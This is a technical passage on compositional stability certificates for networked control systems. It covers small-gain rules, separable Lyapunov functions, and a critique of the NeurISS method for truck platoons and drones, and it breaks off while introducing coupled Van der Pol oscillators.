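One way to handle a query that is too large is to split it. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) describes CoVeNN, a tool that splits the neural network by layers. CoVeNN proves that the early layers always produce values in some set A, and then that the later layers behave correctly for every input in A. If A is too large, the second proof fails and the tool refines A. On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many as other leading verifiers.

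Splitting the network mainly saves memory, but it loses precision at the cut. The set A may contain combinations of values that the early layers never produce, and the later layers must behave correctly on those too. A more basic limitation for certificates is that the networks are often small and the difficulty comes from the number of state variables, which splitting the network doesn't reduce. Ten two-state vehicles have 20 state variables however many pieces the network has, whereas splitting the plant itself does reduce that number.

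Another way is to check the certificate while the system runs, as Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu proposed in 2025. Their monitor verifies the barrier conditions only over a region the system could reach from its current state in the near future. This region is small, so a few boxes may cover it even when the full state space would need too many to check. The monitor can also catch a faulty certificate that nobody managed to verify beforehand.

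Checking the certificate while the vehicle is moving gives up the guarantee before departure. A pass covers only the look-ahead period, so the check must be repeated fast enough to keep up with the vehicle. When a check fails, the system needs a fallback that is still safe from its current state. A truck can brake, for example, but in a platoon the truck behind it must then be able to brake in time too.

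## How certificates for the parts prove something about the whole

Engineers divide the plant into subsystems and give each one its own function Vᵢ, which depends only on that subsystem's state xᵢ. When they check whether Vᵢ decreases, they treat the neighbours' states as disturbances that can take any permitted value.

These checks are not enough by themselves, because stable subsystems can form an unstable network. Suppose two subsystems follow

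dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁.

Each subsystem returns to zero as long as the other stays at zero. But if both start at 1, they grow, and grow faster as they get larger. A composition rule excludes such cases by limiting the gains, which measure how strongly one subsystem's value can push up another's. The proofs of the three rules below all show that the subsystem with the largest suitably scaled value at any moment has neighbours too weak to push it higher.

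### The max form

Let γᵢⱼ be the gain from subsystem j to subsystem i, an increasing function with γᵢⱼ(0) = 0. The max form has two conditions:

- Vᵢ falls whenever Vᵢ > γᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j.
- γᵢⱼ(s) < s for every s > 0. In the usual phrase, the gains lie below the identity.

Then V = maxᵢ Vᵢ is a Lyapunov function for the whole network. To prove this, take any state other than the target and let i be a subsystem with the largest value. Every neighbour has Vⱼ ≤ Vᵢ, so γᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) ≤ γᵢⱼ(Vᵢ) < Vᵢ, and Vᵢ must fall. The same argument applies to every subsystem tied for the largest value. All the others are strictly lower and stay below the tied values for at least a short time, so the maximum falls.

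As an example, suppose the gap errors in a column of trucks follow

deᵢ/dt = −eᵢ + 0.3eᵢ₋₁ + 0.4eᵢ₊₁

and let Vᵢ = |eᵢ|. A truck's error shrinks whenever it exceeds 0.7 times the larger of its neighbours' errors, so the gain is γ(s) = 0.7s. If the worst error in the column is 2 metres, it shrinks by at least 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 metres per second. This holds for ten trucks and for a thousand.

Gains above the identity are sometimes acceptable, because rescaling the functions can bring them down. Jiang, Mareels and Wang (1996) proved this for two subsystems in *A Lyapunov formulation of the nonlinear small-gain theorem for interconnected ISS systems*, provided that the two gains, applied one after the other, lie below the identity. For example, suppose V₁ falls whenever V₁ > 2V₂, and V₂ falls whenever V₂ > 0.3V₁. The first gain is above 1, but the product of the two is only 0.6. If we replace V₂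 with W₂ = V₂/0.4, then V₁ falls whenever V₁ > 0.8W₂, and W₂ falls whenever W₂ > 0.75V₁. Both gains are now below 1, so max(V₁, W₂) is a Lyapunov function. Any divisor between 0.3 and 0.5 would work.

*Small Gain Theorems for Large Scale Systems* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2010) extends the construction to any finite number of subsystems with the function V = maxᵢ σᵢ⁻¹(Vᵢ), where each σᵢ is an increasing function that replaces the factor 0.4. If the gains combine through a maximum, as they do here, suitable scalings exist when the gains around every loop of the coupling graph compose to a function below the identity. *Lyapunov formulation of ISS cyclic-small-gain in continuous-time dynamical networks* (Liu, Hill and Jiang, 2011) also builds the network's function from the subsystems' functions under this loop condition. *Lyapunov-ISS cyclic-small-gain in hybrid dynamical networks* (Liu,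 Jiang and Hill) covers networks that mix continuous and discrete time. It first proves the theorem for gains below the identity, then shows how to transform any network that meets the loop condition into one with such gains.

If disturbances are present and Vᵢ falls only when it also exceeds some function γᵤ of the largest disturbance, the proof still works as long as V is above that level. The network is then input-to-state stable (ISS), and V settles at or below that level.

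### The row-sum form

The max form puts no limit on a subsystem whose value is low. This is harmless in continuous time, because a value cannot jump and starts to fall once it exceeds its neighbours' scaled values. In discrete time, a low value could jump above all the others in a single step, so discrete-time rules bound the next value from every state.

Zhou and colleagues use the row-sum form. At each step k, every subsystem must satisfy

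Vᵢ(xᵢ,ₖ₊₁) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ,ₖ) + ψ|dᵢ,ₖ|.

The γᵢⱼ are now plain numbers, the sum includes subsystem i itself, and ψ measures how strongly a disturbance acts. The small-gain condition requires the γᵢⱼ in each row to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1.

For the proof, let Mₖ be the largest of the values at step k and d the largest disturbance that ever occurs. Replacing every Vⱼ on the right by Mₖ can only increase the sum, so

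Mₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ε)Mₖ + ψd.

Applying this k times gives

Mₖ ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏM₀ + ψd(1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …) = (1 − ε)ᵏM₀ + ψd/ε.

The number of subsystems does not appear anywhere in this bound.

In an example platoon, each truck's next value is at most 0.6 times its current value plus 0.3 times that of the truck ahead, plus ψd. The weights add up to 0.9, so ε = 0.1 and the disturbances contribute at most 10ψd. The effect of the initial errors falls by 90 percent within 22 steps. With ψ = 1, a platoon of any length therefore has the same ceiling as the single truck with eₖ₊₁ = 0.9eₖ + dₖ.

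The errors can still grow along the column while staying under the ceiling. The front truck has no truck ahead of it, so in the worst case its value settles at ψd/0.4 = 2.5ψd. The next truck's value can reach 4.4ψd, and the one after that 5.8ψd. These worst cases approach 10ψd towards the rear of a long column but never exceed it.

To turn the bound on values into a bound on states, Zhou and colleagues also require each Vᵢ to lie between two functions of |xᵢ| that are the same for every subsystem. If Vᵢ is always between a|xᵢ| and b|xᵢ|, the platoon satisfies

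|xᵢ,ₖ| ≤ (b/a) × 0.9ᵏ × maxⱼ|xⱼ,₀| + 10ψd/a.

This is scalable ISS (sISS), provided that a, b, ψ and ε stay the same when the platoon gets longer.

### The matrix form

A row of weights that adds up to more than 1 may still be acceptable if the other rows compensate for it. The matrix form takes all the rows into account together. In continuous time, suppose that each subsystem satisfies

dVᵢ/dt ≤ λᵢᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ λᵢⱼVⱼ.

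The number λᵢᵢ is usually negative and describes the subsystem's own decay. The numbers λᵢⱼ describe the influence of its neighbours and are never negative. Together they form a matrix Λ, which is called a Metzler matrix because it has no negative entries off the diagonal. The list (V₁, …, V_N) is a vector Lyapunov function. Liu, Meng and colleagues trace the idea to the 1960s and write that it became popular for large systems in the 1970s and 1980s.

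The proof compares the network with a simpler linear system, dy/dt = Λy, which has one number yᵢ for each subsystem. If each yᵢ starts at or above Vᵢ, it stays there. Before any Vᵢ could first exceed its yᵢ, the two would have to be equal, with every other Vⱼ still at or below yⱼ. At that moment Vᵢ changes at a rate of at most λᵢᵢyᵢ + Σλᵢⱼyⱼ, because the λᵢⱼ are not negative, and this is the rate of yᵢ. (A rigorous proof adds a tiny constant to the rate of y, then lets that constant shrink to zero.) So if y goes to zero, all the Vᵢ do too.

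The comparison system goes to zero from every start exactly when Λ is Hurwitz, which means that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. For a Metzler matrix, two other tests are equivalent:

- There is a list p of positive numbers such that every entry of Λp is negative.
- −Λ is a nonsingular M-matrix, which for a matrix of this kind means that it has an inverse with no negative entries.

The list p also defines a region that trajectories cannot leave. Let r be the largest of the ratios Vᵢ/pᵢ. For any subsystem i whose ratio equals r, dVᵢ/dt is at most r times the i-th entry of Λp. That entry is negative, so r falls. Trajectories therefore stay in the box of states with Vᵢ ≤ rpᵢ for every i, as long as the inequalities hold throughout that box.

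A case with two subsystems shows where the limit lies. Let

dV₁/dt ≤ −2V₁ + V₂

dV₂/dt ≤ cV₁ − 3V₂,

where c is the strength of the coupling from subsystem 1 to subsystem 2. With c = 4, the list p = (1, 1.5) gives Λp = (−0.5, −0.5), so the network is stable. The eigenvalues are about −0.44 and −4.56. The inverse of −Λ has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 1), and it also gives the effect of disturbances. If these add at most 0.1 to each rate, V₁ settles at or below 0.2 and V₂ at or below 0.3.

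With c = 8, the test fails because the second entry of p would have to be both less than 2 times and more than 8/3 times the first. One eigenvalue is now +0.37, so the comparison system grows. The real network may still be stable, but these inequalities no longer prove that it is.

The change happens at c = 6, and the loop condition gives the same limit. V₁ falls when it exceeds half of V₂, and V₂ falls when it exceeds c/3 times V₁. The product of these two gains is c/6, which is below 1 exactly when c is below 6.

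The loop condition is valid only for gains that combine through a maximum. For linear gains that add up, the right condition is that the spectral radius of the gain matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. With more than two subsystems, the loop condition can hold when the spectral radius condition fails. Suppose each of three subsystems satisfies dVᵢ/dt ≤ −Vᵢ + 0.6Vⱼ + 0.6Vₖ, where j and k are the other two. The product of the gains around every loop is either 0.36 or 0.216, so the loop condition holds. But the spectral radius is 1.2, and when all three values are equal, the right-hand side is +0.2Vᵢ, so the bound grows. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* presents its nonlinear condition as an extension of the spectral radius condition.

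### When the network grows

Passing a test at every network size does not guarantee sISS, because the bounds may still grow with the size. Suppose the row sums are 1 − 1/N in a network of N subsystems. Every such network passes the row-sum test, but ε is 1/N, so the bound on the effect of disturbances is Nψd, which grows with N.

Rescaling can hide the same problem. *Applications of the general Lyapunov ISS small-gain theorem for networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2008) constructs a Lyapunov function for a formation in which each vehicle follows another. The coupling graph has no loops, so suitable scales always exist. The engineer picks one for the leader, then a large enough one for the next vehicle, and so on. But if each vehicle's gain from the one ahead is 1.2, the scale has to grow by a factor of more than 1.2 per vehicle. At 1.25 per vehicle, the hundredth scale is nearly four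 billion times the first. The theorem still holds, but its bound for the last vehicle is too loose to be useful in practice.

The eigenvalues of a finite matrix can be misleading, as the platoon shows. If the weights change from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5, all the eigenvalues of the weight matrix are 0.6 for a platoon of any finite length, so without disturbances every value eventually goes to zero. But if all the values start at 1, the bound for the hundredth truck grows by ten percent per step for 99 steps and passes 12,000 before the influence of the front of the column begins to slow its growth.

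An infinite column has no front truck to stop the growth. Its weight matrix becomes an operator on infinite lists, and the spectral radius of that operator is 1.1, not 0.6. Infinite networks are therefore a useful stand-in for very large networks whose exact size is unknown. In *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks*, Kawan, Mironchenko and colleagues (2019) prove that a continuous-time infinite network is exponentially ISS if each subsystem converges exponentially, with linear gains that are summed, and the spectral radius is below 1. They also show that the spectral radius condition cannot be relaxed under their assumptions.

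The loop condition does not carry over to infinite networks in the same way. The 2023 survey *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* reports that the max-form conditions developed for finite networks do not guarantee the stability of infinite ones, even when all subsystems are linear. An alternative is to require each gain to lie below the identity function, but Kawan and colleagues consider this conservative.

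### Stable networks that fail the tests

All three rules are sufficient conditions, and many stable networks fail them. One cause is that gains record only the strength of a coupling and not its direction. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 3x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 3x₁.

With Vᵢ = |xᵢ|, the matrix Λ has −1 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, so the test fails. Yet the sum x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate −2(x₁² + x₂²), because the coupling terms +6x₁x₂ and −6x₁x₂ cancel. The network is stable however strong this equal and opposite coupling becomes.

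In a loop, the delay between cause and effect also matters. Let three subsystems influence one another in a ring, with negative feedback of strength k from the last to the first:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − kx₃

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁

dx₃/dt = −x₃ + x₂.

The small-gain condition requires k < 1, but the ring is stable up to k = 8, because its eigenvalues s satisfy (s + 1)³ = −k and the largest real part among them is −1 + ½k^(1/3). *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) obtains this limit from the secant criterion, which uses the timing of the feedback as well as its strength. For a ring of n identical subsystems, the limit is 1/cos(π/n)ⁿ, which falls to 4 for four subsystems and about 1.65 for ten, so the small-gain condition rules out fewer stable values of k on longer rings.

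If the feedback were positive, the ring would become unstable at k = 1. The small-gain limit is therefore the best possible when only the strengths of the couplings are known, not their signs. In some networks all the couplings push in the same direction, and the limit is exact. For linear monotone systems, *Stability Analysis of Monotone Systems via Max-separable Lyapunov Functions* (2016) shows that a Lyapunov function in max form exists exactly when the system is stable. *A Contractive Approach to Separable Lyapunov Functions for Monotone Systems* (Coogan, 2017) gives conditions for both max and sum forms in nonlinear monotone systems whose trajectories approach one another.

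The choice of the functions Vᵢ also affects the result. Dashkovskiy and colleagues compute gains for linear subsystems by replacing each coupling matrix with its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This assumes that the neighbour always pushes in the worst direction. Liu, Meng and colleagues call their matrix test inherently conservative because it uses norms and quadratic functions. With other functions, the gains of the same network might be small enough.

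No choice of Vᵢ works for a subsystem that is unstable by itself and depends on its neighbours to stabilise it, because the rules require Vᵢ to fall when all the neighbours are at their targets.

### Sums of subsystem functions

In the example with the cancelling terms, a sum worked where the other rules failed. A function is separable if it is a sum V₁(x₁) + … + V_N(x_N) whose terms each depend on only one subsystem. The matrix form always provides such a sum. If Λ is a Hurwitz Metzler matrix, there are positive weights rᵢ for which Σrᵢλᵢⱼ is negative in every column j, so ΣrᵢVᵢ decreases. In the example with c = 4, the weights 2.5 and 1 work because the time derivative of 2.5V₁ + V₂ is at most −V₁ − 0.5V₂.

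However, a sum certifies a smaller region than the box from the matrix form. If the inequalities hold only for V₁ ≤ 1 and V₂ ≤ 1.5, the matrix form certifies that whole rectangle of values, while the sum certifies the triangle 2.5V₁ + V₂ ≤ 1.5, which is 30 percent of the rectangle. With N subsystems, the sum's region is at most 1/N! of the box, or less than one part in three million for ten subsystems. Liu, Meng and colleagues give the box shape as an advantage of vector Lyapunov functions.

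A weighted sum of separate functions can also exist where the small-gain condition fails. *A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems* describes how the secant criterion leads to such a sum for a ring with negative feedback.

In *Examples for separable control Lyapunov functions and their neural network approximation*, Grüne and Sperl ask when a control Lyapunov function can be written as a sum of subsystem functions before the controller is chosen. A control Lyapunov function is one that, at every state except the target, some control action can make decrease. They use a 2020 result by Chen and Astolfi about active subsystems. A subsystem is active if its controller can make the subsystem's own decay outweigh its neighbours' influence by any desired factor. If every subsystem has a suitable input-to-state stability (ISS) Lyapunov function with quadratic gains,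 and every loop of the coupling graph contains at least one active subsystem, then a weighted sum of these functions is a control Lyapunov function for the whole system. Other gains need an additional condition.

One of their examples is the loop

dx₁/dt = x₃ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ + x₁²

dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃.

The control u acts on the first subsystem, which is active. The sum x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is a control Lyapunov function. If x₁ is not zero, a large enough u of the opposite sign makes the sum decrease. If x₁ is zero, u does not affect the sum's rate of change, which is −2x₂² + 2x₂x₃ − 2x₃². This is negative unless x₂ and x₃ are both zero.

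Grüne and Sperl then change the third equation to dx₃/dt = x₂ + x₃, along with a detail of the second, and prove that the new system has no separable control Lyapunov function. When x₁ and x₂ are zero, their terms in the sum are at their minimum, so the sum can only fall if V₃ falls. But x₃ now moves away from zero, where V₃ has its minimum.

### What neural networks gain from a sum

Separable functions are much easier to approximate. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (Grüne, 2020) compares how many neurons a network needs to come within η of a Lyapunov function in n dimensions. For functions with bounded slopes and no special structure, the number of neurons in a single-hidden-layer network may have to grow like (1/η)ⁿ. If the function is separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on one subsystem, and each subsystem has at most d states, growth like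 nᵈ⁺¹/ηᵈ is enough.

The proof gives each subsystem its own small group of neurons. There are at most n subsystems, so an error of η/n for each keeps the total below η. Each group needs roughly (n/η)ᵈ neurons, so n groups need roughly n(n/η)ᵈ. For 20 states in subsystems of two, with η = 0.1, the formulas give 10²⁰ neurons without the subsystem structure and 800,000 with it, leaving out constant factors. The number of neurons still grows exponentially with d, so the subsystems have to stay small.

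The engineer does not need to know the subsystems in advance. Grüne puts a linear layer in front of the groups, and training adjusts it to find suitable coordinates. He tested this by mixing the ten states of five weakly coupled two-dimensional subsystems with a random matrix. A network with 2,671 parameters learned an approximate Lyapunov function from 400,000 sampled states in 266 seconds. Grüne and Sperl report a similar effect on their counterexample, where training gave no satisfactory result in the original coordinates but improved when the network could change them.

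The training objective has to allow a separable solution. In a two-dimensional test, Grüne first required the function to decrease at exactly the rate |x|². Training failed, and the learned function's minimum was not at the target. When he instead required a decrease of at least |x|², training succeeded in 48 seconds. A system can have many Lyapunov functions, and the one that decreases at exactly the required rate need not be a sum.

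A network without an exact separable function may still have a good separable approximation. *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks* (2025) proves this for functions in which the influence of one subsystem on another fades, either exponentially or polynomially, with distance in the coupling graph.

All these results concern the size of the network that stores the function, and Grüne's first version of the theorem, *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (2020), limits its claim to storage. An approximation of a Lyapunov function may violate the decrease condition, because a small error in V can come with a large error in its slope. Grüne writes that his functions appear to satisfy the conditions except very close to the target, but that it is unclear how to verify this rigorously in high dimensions.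 Grüne and Sperl also do not guarantee that their learned function satisfies the conditions on the whole domain.

Verification remains expensive because the decrease condition for a sum,

∇V₁ · f₁ + … + ∇V_N · f_N < 0,

still involves the joint state. A verifier cannot simply check that each term is negative, because a neighbour may push one term above zero while the others outweigh it. The gains solve this by bounding each term using only the values of the subsystem and its neighbours. The verifier then has to prove N inequalities with a few variables each, and the small-gain condition on the resulting table of numbers takes little computation even for hundreds of subsystems.

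## Trucks and drones: certificates trained on a few units and used on a hundred

Each inequality in a compositional certificate involves only a subsystem and its neighbours, which makes it easier to train on and verify. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained certificates and controllers on five trucks and four drones, then ran the controllers on a hundred of each without further training. Their method, NeurISS (short for "neural ISS Lyapunov functions"), was the first in a series of learned compositional certificates. Later work changed its training loss, closed a gap in its transfer argument and added the verification it lacked.

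### One small function per truck

NeurISS uses the max form of the small-gain rule. Each truck has a controller that sees only its own two gaps and speed, and a function Vᵢ of the same three numbers. The condition on truck i is

if Vᵢ ≥ χᵢ · (largest Vⱼ among the neighbours), then dVᵢ/dt ≤ −αᵢVᵢ.

The gain χᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts, and αᵢ is a rate of decrease that the designers choose in advance. Each function has the form

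V(x) = |Sx|² + |p(x)|² + q(x),

where S is a trained matrix, p and q are small neural networks, and the last layer of q replaces negative outputs by zero. V is therefore never negative, but this form does not make it zero at the target or positive elsewhere. A penalty pushes V towards zero at sampled target states. The useless function V = 0 would pass that penalty and the if-then condition too, and only the safety margins in the rest of the loss discourage it.

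All the trucks in the middle of the column share one function and one controller, and the first and last controlled trucks share another pair. All the drones share one function and one controller, so a hundred drones need no more trained weights than four.

### A penalty for an if-then condition

Training by gradient descent needs a number that shrinks as a violation gets smaller, whereas an if-then statement is simply true or false. Zhang and colleagues measure its two halves separately:

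A = max(0, Vᵢ − χᵢ · (largest Vⱼ) + εA)

B = max(0, dVᵢ/dt + αᵢVᵢ + εB).

A is zero when the truck's value is low enough for the condition not to apply, and B is zero when the value falls fast enough. The constants εA and εB are the margins. The training loss is a weighted sum of A, B, the penalty at the target, and a penalty for differing from an existing controller, such as a classical linear one.

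The condition holds if either A or B is zero, but the loss adds the two, so it can penalise trucks that satisfy the condition. Suppose χ = 0.7 and α = 1, with no margins. If a truck has the value 1, rising at a rate of 0.5, and its worst neighbour has the value 4, the condition does not require the truck's value to fall, because 1 is below 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, yet B is 1.5. If a truck has the value 4, falling at a rate of 5, and its worst neighbour has the value 1, the truck's value falls fast enough to satisfy the condition, yet A is 3.3.

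The sum can never reach zero for a whole column, because the truck with the largest value always exceeds its neighbours' scaled values, which makes its A positive. Zhang and colleagues give B 500 times the weight of A for trucks and 300 times for drones. In effect, they train every value to fall at every sampled state, whatever the neighbours are doing. The loss is still positive at the end of training, and one cannot tell from its size whether the if-then condition holds.

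A better penalty is the smaller of A and B, which (without margins) is zero exactly when the condition holds. Zhang and colleagues decided against comparing the two because A measures a value and B a rate, but rescaling either one affects only which half of the condition training works on, not whether the smaller is zero. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind for an if-then condition that also covers delayed messages. This penalty would be zero for both trucks in the example.

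The gain appears only in A, and A shrinks when the gain rises, so training never pushes the gain down. To keep it below 1, Zhang and colleagues set χᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−kᵢ)) and train kᵢ, which can be any real number. A gain close to 1 is acceptable because the max form requires only a gain below 1.

Training first imitates the existing controller, then fits V to that controller using B alone, and finally adjusts the controllers, functions and gains together. This takes 10,000 rounds, most with 2,048 randomly drawn states each.

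### From five trucks to any number

The transfer lemma of Zhang and colleagues gives conditions under which the functions from a small system also work for a larger one. For each unit j of the large system there must be a map τⱼ that sends j and its neighbours to different units of the small system, with three properties:

- The neighbours of j go exactly to the neighbours of τⱼ(j).
- Unit j has the same dynamics as τⱼ(j).
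- If j and another unit k have a common neighbour, τⱼ and τₖ send it to units with the same function V.

Unit j can then use the controller and function of τⱼ(j). The proof takes the condition for τⱼ(j), which involves only that unit and its neighbours, and renames the units. This is valid only if the renamed condition assigns each neighbour the function that neighbour actually uses.

In the published example, the small system has five controlled trucks between a leading truck 0 and a last truck 6. Trucks 2, 3 and 4 share a function and a controller. The long column has n > 5 controlled trucks. The table lists where each map sends the truck ahead, the truck itself and the truck behind.

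| Truck in the long column | Published map | Repaired map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 to n − 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| n − 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| n | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

The published map fails at truck 2. It sends truck 1 to truck 2 of the small system, so the copied condition evaluates truck 1's state with V₂, but the long column's certificate uses V₁ for that truck. Suppose truck 1 is in a state where V₂ would be 1 and V₁ is 0.1, truck 3 is at its target, and the gain is 0.7. The copied condition guarantees that truck 2's value falls when it is at least 0.7. The long column's certificate requires it to fall whenever it is at least 0.07, so the required decrease is not guaranteed between 0.07 and 0.7. The same mismatch occurs at truck n − 1, whose map assigns V₄ to truck n instead of V₅.

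The lemma's third property does not rule out this error, because truck 1 is a neighbour of only one controlled truck and so is never a common neighbour. The proof still assumes the functions agree there.

The repaired map sends truck 2 to truck 2 of the small system, whose neighbours use V₁ and V₃, and sends truck n − 1 to truck 4, whose neighbours use V₃ and V₅. Every truck then has the function used for it in its neighbours' conditions. Each truck keeps the function and controller that Zhang and colleagues gave it, so the repair changes only the proof.

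In 2026, Zhou and colleagues closed the gap in the lemma itself. Their consistency condition covers every unit that belongs to two neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood includes the unit at its centre. Truck 1 belongs to its own neighbourhood and to truck 2's, so the published map fails this condition and the repaired one satisfies it. Their 2025 transfer theorem uses one map for the whole system. That map never sends two units to the same unit, so the theorem can't transfer a certificate from a small system to a larger one.

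Sharing functions this way requires at least five trucks, because a truck in the middle of a long column has middle trucks on both sides, and no truck in a column of four does.

The drones do not meet the lemma's conditions. In a two-by-two grid, every drone is at a corner and has two neighbours, but 64 of the 100 drones in a ten-by-ten grid have four. The maps cannot send these 64 to any drone in the small grid. A three-by-three grid would have been large enough, because it has corners, edges and a centre.

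### Unknown speeds and weights

Zhang and colleagues cover uncertain parameters with another lemma. It applies to dynamics of the form

dxᵢ/dt = hᵢ(x; β) + gᵢ(x; β)uᵢ,

where β is a list of unknown parameters. Both h and g must be affine in β, which means a fixed part plus parts proportional to the parameters. Suppose the same functions and controllers satisfy the if-then condition at several parameter values β₁, …, βₘ. They then satisfy it at every weighted average of these values.

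The "if" half does not contain β. The dynamics are affine in β, so the rate dVᵢ/dt, which is the gradient of Vᵢ multiplied by the dynamics, is affine in β too. The rate at an average of parameter values is therefore the average of the rates at those values. If each of those rates is at most −αᵢVᵢ, the rate at the average is too.

In the platoon, the unknown parameter is the common speed of the two uncontrolled trucks at the ends. If it lies between 0 and 4, checking speeds 0 and 4 is enough. For example, if truck 1's value changes at a rate of −3 when the leader stands still and −1 when it drives at speed 4, the rate at speed 1 is −2.5. The argument holds at each instant, so the leader may also change speed.

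A truck's acceleration is force divided by mass, so when the mass is unknown, the parameter has to be 1/m instead of m. The controller must also work without knowing β. In discrete time, Zhou and colleagues must also assume that V is convex, because the next state is an average of the possible next states. Only if V is convex is its value at an average of states guaranteed to be no larger than the average of its values at those states.

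### What the simulations showed

Zhang and colleagues tested NeurISS on four small systems. Microgrid5 consists of five connected microgrids whose voltages and phase angles should return to set values. GridVoltage8 is a power line with eight nodes, where the controllers adjust reactive power to hold the voltage at its nominal level. In Platoon5, five trucks spread out behind a leader whose speed keeps changing. In Drone2x2, four drones take off and fly in formation, moving only in a vertical plane.

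The experiments compare NeurISS with three reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error from a reward. PPO trains one central controller, LYPPO adds a learned Lyapunov function as a guide, and MAPPO trains separate controllers for the units. Another baseline learns a single certificate for the joint state. The conventional baselines are a linear controller for vehicles and, for power systems, a droop controller, which reacts in proportion to the deviation. The table gives the mean rewards, and a higher reward means less accumulated error.

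| Method | Microgrid5 | GridVoltage8 | Platoon5 | Drone2x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurISS | 2,027 | 2,484 | 2,055 | 1,714 |
| Single certificate | 1,887 | 1,078 | 1,979 | 872 |
| PPO | 1,971 | 1,087 | 1,489 | 1,489 |
| LYPPO | 2,235 | 1,086 | 707 | 41 |
| MAPPO | 1,935 | 1,086 | 1,881 | 1,549 |
| Conventional controller | 1,431 | 2,252 | 1,895 | 1,209 |

LYPPO did best on the microgrids, the only system where NeurISS came second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to LYPPO's reward, which favours fast convergence, while NeurISS is trained only to reach the target. LYPPO did much worse on the trucks and drones, they say, because a correct Lyapunov function for the joint state is hard to find.

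Some of the gaps in the table are not very informative. On GridVoltage8, the three reinforcement-learning methods quickly drove the simulated grid into states that the power-flow software could not solve. Zhang and colleagues then assumed a fixed voltage error of 10 percent, which is why the three methods have nearly equal scores. On Platoon5, NeurISS leads the single certificate by 76 points, but its standard deviation over four training runs is 96. The two PPO entries for vehicles are identical, including the standard deviation, so at least one is probably a copying error.

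For the large tests, Zhang and colleagues kept only the methods with a separate controller for each unit. They estimated that training a centralised controller for the ten-by-ten drone system would take about 250 hours. With 100 trucks, NeurISS scored 1,920, against 1,817 for MAPPO and 1,813 for the linear controller. With 100 drones, NeurISS scored 44,723, against 26,594 for MAPPO and 44,184 for the linear controller. NeurISS also had the smallest tracking error over time in both systems.

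Zhang and colleagues summarise the large tests as a reduction in tracking error of up to 75 percent compared with reinforcement learning. The drone scores are consistent with this. The reward at each step was 100 minus the differences between opposite gaps, summed over all drones. If the score is the plain sum over the 500 simulated steps, the average difference per drone was 0.11 for NeurISS, 77 percent lower than the 0.47 for MAPPO. The linear controller, a much older method, averaged 0.12, so NeurISS improved on it by only 9 percent. Most of the summed difference may come from the start of the flight, when every controller has large errors to correct.

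### "Certifiably stable"

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that NeurISS finds "certifiably stable controllers" for networks of up to 100 subsystems. In their conclusion they acknowledge that the functions are "only candidate ISS Lyapunov functions", because they were trained on finitely many samples and never verified. The conclusion is the accurate description, since the transfer lemma extends a proof for five trucks to a hundred and they had no proof for five.

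No exact certificate can exist for the trucks with the target that Zhang and colleagues chose. Each truck's function has to be zero whenever the gaps in front of and behind the truck are equal, whatever its speed. Suppose all the gaps are 1, truck 3 drives at speed 1 and all the others drive at speed 2. Every function is then zero. But truck 3's front gap is growing and its rear gap is shrinking, so a moment later the two gaps differ and its function is positive. The largest value in the column has then risen, which could not happen if the functions met all the conditions. These gaps and speeds are well inside the region from which the training states were drawn.

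The drones have the same problem, because their target fixes the gaps and the tilt but not the velocities. A usable target would also have to fix at least each unit's velocity relative to the rest of the formation.

The simulations fit this analysis. A certificate valid for every leader speed would guarantee that the gap differences go to zero, even when the leader keeps changing speed. Zhang and colleagues report that the error could not reach zero because the leader's trajectory was partly unknown and changed quickly. Their controllers may still keep a column well spaced, but only the simulations support that.

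With a suitable target, verification would have been a fairly small task, because the condition for one truck involves at most nine numbers, three for each of three trucks, plus the leader's speed for the trucks at the ends. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues replaced the if-then condition with the row-sum form, ran a verifier on the trained functions and retrained on the violations it found. With NeurISS, their baseline for string stability, the speed error grew by up to 12 percent from one vehicle to the next under the stronger of two disturbances. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues kept an if-then condition and checked it on grids with margins, for systems of up to 50 units.

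## Ten coupled oscillators: a solver-checked region of attraction in twenty dimensions

NeurISS came without a proof, even for five trucks, but in 2024 Liu and colleagues gave one for a different kind of network. They trained a neural Lyapunov function for each of ten oscillators separately, then coupled the oscillators into a system with 20 state variables. Using the solver dReal, they proved that this system, which has no controller, comes to rest from every starting state in a certain set.

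### A spring whose friction changes sign

Each unit is a reversed Van der Pol oscillator with two states:

dxᵢ₁/dt = −xᵢ₂

dxᵢ₂/dt = xᵢ₁ − μᵢ(1 − xᵢ₁²)xᵢ₂ + Σⱼ μᵢⱼxᵢ₁xⱼ₂.

Without the sum, each oscillator is a mass on a spring with position xᵢ₁, velocity −xᵢ₂ and friction proportional to 1 − xᵢ₁². Friction slows the mass within one unit of the centre, but farther out it is negative and speeds the mass up. Small swings therefore die out, while large ones grow without limit. A closed curve in the plane of the two states separates them and reaches about two units to either side of the centre. Its interior is the region of attraction of a single oscillator. The ten values of μᵢ were drawn at random and range from 0.62 to 2.4.

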